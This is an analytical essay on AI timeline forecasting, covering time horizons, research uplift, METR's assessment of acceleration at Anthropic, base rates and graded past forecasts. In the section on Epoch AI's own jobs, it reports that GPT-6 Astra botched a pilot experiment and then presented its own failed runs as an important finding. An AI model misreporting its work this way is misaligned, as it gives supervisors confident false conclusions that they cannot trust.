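The case for a slowdown rests on how developers achieved the recent gains. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning. Developers could expand that kind of training very quickly while it was a small share of their spending, but growth should slow once it is a large share. The post expected this slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time stayed at four months until mid-2027 and then returned to seven, one-year tasks would be feasible in spring 2029.

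The slowdown was not visible by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures. These mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the model's answers and reward correct ones, and Epoch AI warned that progress may not have accelerated elsewhere. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, but was uncertain about the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

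### Tests and real work

The tasks in METR's original set are much tidier than most paid work. The instructions are complete and don't change partway through, and a program checks whether the result is acceptable. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

In one exercise of this kind, from the November 2026 update, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Judgment is improving too, but we can't calculate a doubling time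 from two verbal ratings.

Ramez Naam thinks horizons are badly misleading about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. He converts the best index scores of September 2026 into a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which is about 9 minutes.

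The conversion accounts for part of that gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from the index, and the last 80% horizon that METR measured on its old tasks was 3.1 hours, about 15 times OpenAI's figure. Some real requests are also impossible for anyone to complete as written, and if more than a fifth are like that, no AI could reach 80%. Still, a fifteenfold gap is almost four doublings, enough to delay the extrapolated dates by 16 months at the faster pace and by more than two years at the slower one. If the gap is also widening, as Naam argues, the delay would keep growing.

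#### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tested models on work from its own office, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Its staff grade the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task.

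A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way there, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment, it set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A supervisor who didn't look closely would have received a confident report with a false conclusion, which can be worse than no report.

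The second round, in November, used newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster who knew only those scores would have expected similar results.

The result of "none on any task" is less conclusive than it sounds. Epoch AI had earlier removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, only tasks that AI can't yet do will remain. The test is also small, with 11 tasks in the October round, all from one research organisation.

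The all-or-nothing standard also makes it hard to predict when automation will show up in the economy. If a model meets 82% of a task's requirements, an employee still has to find and fix the rest, and the saving may be small. Once the model meets all of them, the employer can hand over the whole task. Test scores could therefore rise steadily for years with little automation, and then many tasks could be automated within a few months if models begin to meet all their requirements at about the same time.

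## Forecasts from how much AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drives it will stay the same. People working at human speed did nearly all the research behind the trends in time horizons and test scores. If AI now does a growing share of the research, AI systems should improve faster than those trends suggest. Forecasters therefore try to measure uplift, which is how many times faster a person or team works with AI assistance. An engineer with an uplift of 2 finishes in one day what would otherwise take two.

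The AI Futures Project had another reason for switching to this evidence. It used to forecast when the Automated Coder (AI so useful that a company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding) would arrive by estimating the time horizon such a system would need, but nobody knows what that horizon is. In April 2026, the project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. Uplift has a clearer end point because the definition of an Automated Coder already compares AI's contribution to coding with that of the engineers.

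### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model simulates a leading AI company as it automates its own research. In the first stage, AI takes over the coding. Researchers can then set up experiments sooner, but they still need chips to run them, so the benefit of faster coding eventually levels off. This stage ends when AI can do all of the company's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder.

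In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing and learning from experiments. With better taste, AI learns more from each experiment, so improving taste keeps helping when chips are scarce. The stage is short if AI has good taste by the time it has automated coding. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the company's human researchers unnecessary.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, but each improvement also makes AI better at finding the next. If the second effect is stronger, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no more chips. Otherwise, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more computing power. In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year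 and a 60% chance within three years.

Some of the model's inputs come from data, and others are guesses. One guess is how much better the best researcher's taste is than a typical researcher's, which Lifland raised from a factor of 3.7 to 4 in August 2026. The model extends this ratio far beyond people, though nobody knows whether research works like that. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median and gets four times as much from each experiment, an AI nine standard deviations above would get 4³, or 64, times as much. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of when AI will reach the first milestone more than its forecast of how fast AI will improve afterward.

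### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model's forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive depends on how capable an AI must be to qualify. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated this threshold in three ways, using time horizons, AI companies' revenue and uplift.

The revenue method starts from the observation that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, and Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, consistent with this pattern. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on factors such as how a company divides its chips between serving customers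 and research.

The forecasters gave uplift the most weight. A simple version of their calculation needs only three numbers:

wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers at AI companies had an uplift of 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20, and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give the result as May 2028. Changing one input at a time produces these dates:

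| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 months | June 2029 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The required uplift has the least effect on the forecast date. Using the full model's median of 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. The date depends much more on how much AI helps today and how fast that is changing, both of which researchers can at least try to measure.

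Kokotajlo based his doubling time partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That would mean a doubling about every two months, or every three and a half after allowing for an unusually strong model at the end of the period. He chose five months because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate the benefit by the same proportion, the doubling time is still correct. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey.

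#### The three authors' forecasts

In the full model, uplift grows faster as AI gets closer to automating everything, so its dates can be earlier than those from the simple formula. Each author then adjusted the model's result by judgment. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
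| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors nearly agree on how soon it could happen, but the dates by which they give it a 90% chance are 40 years apart. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. Halstead thought a 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

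Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced such choices. The agreement is therefore partly a sign that his guesses are consistent with one another.

### Measuring uplift

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to assign tasks at random to be done with or without it. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025, and found that AI slowed them down by 20%. It began a larger experiment that August with newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones AI helped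 most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not accurately time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The experiment's estimates, which were speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, are therefore probably too low. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value.

Surveys produce larger estimates. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which technical workers reported that AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. The speed figure is higher because much of what people do faster with AI is work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

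The forecast for 2027 is a problem for exponential extrapolation because the workers reporting the uplift didn't expect it to keep growing exponentially. From 1.3 to 2, uplift minus 1 doubles about every seven months. From 2 to 2.5, it would take about 20 months to double, and at that pace the simple formula puts the Automated Coder in 2033. The forecast is imperfect evidence, since the workers were judging value rather than coding speed and most people have underestimated AI progress lately.

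METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models could not yet automate research, finding that it provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Researchers can also estimate the speedup from what people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies an uplift of more than 2 for researchers, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, would have taken without AI. By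 these estimates, on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors did work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Uplift matters to these forecasts because it should make AI systems improve faster, which can be checked directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether this was happening at Anthropic. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, hiring and AI use. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

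According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

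The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores, which METR measured on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these analyses fit the data about equally well.

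When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The first would weaken the case that AI is speeding up research, while the second would mostly affect comparisons between companies.

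Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed on the figure of two. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what caused the speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to code, but now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

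#### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, one of the conclusions readers most need to be able to check.

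Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic's estimates were similar. In August, it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the document implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

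### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

In November, Cotra estimated that AI would have to make researchers far more than twice as fast to double Anthropic's overall pace of progress, because their labor is only one of the inputs.

Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each normally contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for some of the speedup having other causes.

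Finding better algorithms also takes labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, and a faster pace uses them up sooner. After several months, maintaining the same pace would take even more labor. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 was an uplift of about 10.

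Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to every researcher getting ten days of work time for each day that passes outside. That is much better than having ten times as many researchers, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra found the match striking, although METR had called the polls very loose evidence.

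If better models keep raising uplift, the acceleration compounds. Cotra argued that a simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation is very sensitive to the estimate of how much overall progress has sped up. If the speedup were only 1.3-fold, the low end of what METR thought possible, and algorithms normally supply half the growth, they would need to improve 1.6 times as fast. The labor required at the start would then be about 2.6 times the old level instead of nine times.

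### How METR's estimate led to a forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if the pace of progress had doubled and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the probability of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

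They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
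| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in its inputs. The first three methods all assume that automation won't speed up progress any further, which would tend to make their dates too late. The fourth method gives December if staff reports are accurate, and July if all of the speedup from AI has come in the past year. Davidson's model applies only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

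The last method runs the model many times with different inputs and keeps only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Those runs have a median of February 2027. The median moved later when the forecasters also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May. Very few of the original runs came close to METR's figure, so this method relies on combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered unlikely three months earlier. It also assumes that the model's inputs were wrong rather than its equations. The forecasters looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

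Most of the six methods also rely on information from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they appear in the table. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI speeds up their work, or if the company had an unusually slow period before October 2025, several of the dates are too early.

All of the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, which would require one more step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at nearly all mental work. The AI Futures Project calls its model's treatment of that step very rough.

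These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but one may happen. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that in September, while METR was still at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Suppose someone gives top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance before 2028 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. Their overall forecast is then 34%. Quoting the 35–65% range as an unconditional prediction therefore leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

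### Doubts about 2027

Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind two weeks later. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubling the usual growth rate of compute for experiments would by itself speed up overall progress about 1.24-fold. That would leave a speedup of about 1.6-fold, instead of 2-fold, to attribute to AI.

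A company's supply of chips also affects whether AI research can keep accelerating. The company can move chips from other uses to experiments, but only until it has none left to move. After that, compute for experiments can grow only as fast as the company's total supply.

Tadepalli also thinks the reported uplift is implausible. He had earlier explained the acceleration with an uplift of 7, well below the 12 in the staff polls. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a sevenfold increase in labor makes progress 2.9 times as fast. Losing 91% of the compute for experiments would cancel that gain. By similar reasoning, a company with an uplift of 7 would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

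OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the best models instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3. But GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, so 1.3 measures only the additional benefit of newer models. If GPT-5.2 provided an uplift of 1.5, the total would be about 2, which is still far below 7 or 12. People may also answer more carefully when asked what they would sacrifice than when asked for a multiple.

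Greenblatt had raised similar doubts when Anthropic's staff reported a 4x uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the figure to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, so METR's estimate was well above his forecast too.

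Evidence from one company may not apply to the others. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI on public benchmarks, though its own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If uplift already determined which company leads, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. However, Anthropic and OpenAI may still have much better unreleased models.

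Research also has steps that faster work doesn't shorten. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait a week for it to run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. METR's benchmark estimate avoids part of this problem because it measures improvement in the models instead of the amount of work researchers do. However, it covers mostly tasks with clear answers. Tadepalli argues that the step from automated AI research to superintelligence may depend on gathering data in other fields, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step.

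The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the acceleration seriously but gives the Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

The coming year should help settle the disagreement between Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic's gains came largely from moving chips to experiments, its pace should level off near twice the old rate or fall back. If AI is the main cause and its effect compounds, the pace should keep rising well above that, even if chips don't arrive any faster. Outsiders can tell which explanation is right only if companies publish how much compute they use for experiments, which Anthropic has not done.

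## Base rates and the record of past forecasts

Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project are arguing about what happened inside a few companies over the past year. A forecaster can instead start from how long ambitious research projects usually take. This base rate gives a far lower probability of AGI by a given date than most forecasts drawn from recent AI progress. Forecasters can also check how earlier AI forecasts turned out, since the dates many of them predicted have passed.

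### Counting the years since 1956

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and receives only a yearly update on how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI is in the years ahead. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

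Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success. After N failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance for the next year at 1/(N + 2). But at the start, when N is 0, that comes to 50%, and the chance of AGI within the first ten years comes to 91%. Nobody should have believed that in 1956. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose p, the chance that the first year of research would succeed:

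yearly chance = 1 / (N + 1/p)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. Multiplying the chances of failure for several years in a row cancels most of the terms, so the chance of AGI within the next m years is

m / (N + 1/p + m − 1)

At the end of 2026, N is 70. The ten-year chances are:

| Chance assumed for the first year (p) | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% |
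| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% |

Every row uses the same 70 years of failure, yet the top figure is 13 times the bottom one. Davidson favoured starting values for the yearly chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate. Seventy failures lower that estimate only to 1/370. As Davidson points out, a very low result from this method comes mostly from a low starting value.

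Davidson chose p by comparing AGI with past projects and inventions, and he calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He lists 11 ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. That comparison alone would make p about 1/76 and the ten-year chance 6.5%. But a list of completed projects leaves out those still unfinished, which makes success look quicker than it is. Another comparison is with inventions that transformed work across society, which arrive less than once a century.

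The definition of a trial matters too. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, then a period of rapid growth contains many more trials than a quiet one. These were Davidson's estimates in 2021 of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036:

| What counts as a trial | p = 1/1000 | p = 1/300 | p = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
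| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

(For the lower two rows, Davidson converted p to match the new kind of trial.) He combined these versions using weights he set by intuition, including a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. In its review of AGI forecasts, Epoch AI listed two other models built on broad historical patterns. One extrapolates the rate of major discoveries in AI, and the other is based on how often the economy has shifted to a much faster mode of growth. They gave 15% and 21% by 2100, close to Davidson's 20%.

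The person in isolation would give the same answer today whether AI systems could barely hold a conversation or could finish a week of programming unaided. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out what AI systems could do made his near-term figures too high, because AI was then so far from AGI. The same omission now probably makes them too low.

He meant the result as a starting point, to be combined with other evidence. Suppose today's AI systems are 20 times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives within ten years as in one where it doesn't. A starting estimate of 2.6% then rises to 35%, and one of 12.3% rises to 74%. The starting point still matters, but a forecaster who stops at 2.6% ignores most of what is known about AI.

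### "Twenty years away"

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median of a survey. A survey of many experts therefore counted as one prediction, the same as a journalist's guess.

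Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that both groups favoured a date about 15 to 25 years away. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too distant for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their career.

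They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found that it did not hold. Only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespans they could estimate chose a date within five years of their own expected death.

The comparison between experts and others was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. That option had 62 entries, exactly the number of experts they reported. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

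Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups did differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table can't show which group was more accurate, since most of the dates were still in the future, but it fits the suspicion that people who choose to work on AGI expect it sooner.

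The preference for dates about twenty years away doesn't depend on who was an expert, so the correction doesn't change that finding. But it covers only about a third of the predictions, and some people are in the database more than once. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats the similarity between older and newer predictions as weak evidence that forecasters weren't responding to what they learned. It also notes that predictions a century apart can't all be accurate, though their distribution could still be informative.

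Today's forecasters don't fit well with the old pattern of always answering "twenty years". The Metaculus median for the strong AGI question fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to a little over four in mid-2026. A forecast of twenty years made in 2010 may also still prove right, since it points to 2030.

### Forecasts that have come due

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd was a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and included his own answers:

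| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
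| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd blames two mistakes for his low answers. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the new pace and the old one, but the new pace continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a test that AI almost entirely fails may be only a few such improvements from being solved.

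Other forecasts expected more progress than occurred. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than its historical rate. Todd found that company leaders were also a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

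These results are less independent than they appear. If AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so the past 18 months are closer to one surprise than to ten. The surprise was also largest on tests with clear right answers, while forecasts of AGI depend just as much on other kinds of work.

#### The Millennium Prize problems

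The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Several groups had forecast when AI would solve one, but they were answering different questions:

| Who | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI helps solve one of the problems | By 2040: a quarter gave 81% or more, a quarter gave 30% or less |
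| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem of this kind | Median of about 2054 |
| Metaculus, question opened in 2024 | AI solves one "operating independently", and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |
| Metaculus, question opened in 2020 | AI solves the next one to fall | 38%, around November 2025 |

The wording of the experts' question comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd reports the researchers' median from the 2024 round of Grace's survey. The other two rows are from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters, and isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020).

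AI has now been involved in solving two of them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluids can break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes how a group of AI agents found a case where they do, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. OpenAI checked the work in the proof-checking language Lean.

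On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

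The Riemann proof meets the terms of a forecasting question about AI *helping*, but not one that requires AI to work independently, because Alpöge guided the AI. The Navier–Stokes solution comes closer to independent work. A question that requires a journal article could stay open for a long time, so a forecaster could be right about the mathematics and still lose a bet on the date. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code without a paper, and in late November the proof still lacked a full mathematical explanation and recognition from the Clay Institute, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

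On the looser terms, AI researchers expected a solution in about thirty years, but it came in less than two. Todd had put the chance of an AI solution by December 2027 at 7%. The expert panel did better, but even its optimists were probably surprised by the date. If the chance of a solution is the same in each year the problem remains unsolved, an 81% chance over the 15 years to 2040 works out to about 10% a year, and a 30% chance to a little over 2%.

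#### Can anyone be calibrated about AGI?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 20 unrelated events, there is still about a one in eight chance that none of them happens, so that result would prove very little. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed for such a check.

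AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters can't build a track record of predicting it. The nearest substitute is their record on smaller milestones, and even a good one may not carry over to AGI. A forecaster could predict test scores very well and still misjudge how much work lies between a perfect score and a system that can do most jobs.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it names dates and quantities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared how fast those quantities grew with how fast the scenario said they would. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

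The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model at that time scored 74.5%. The time horizons METR measured grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

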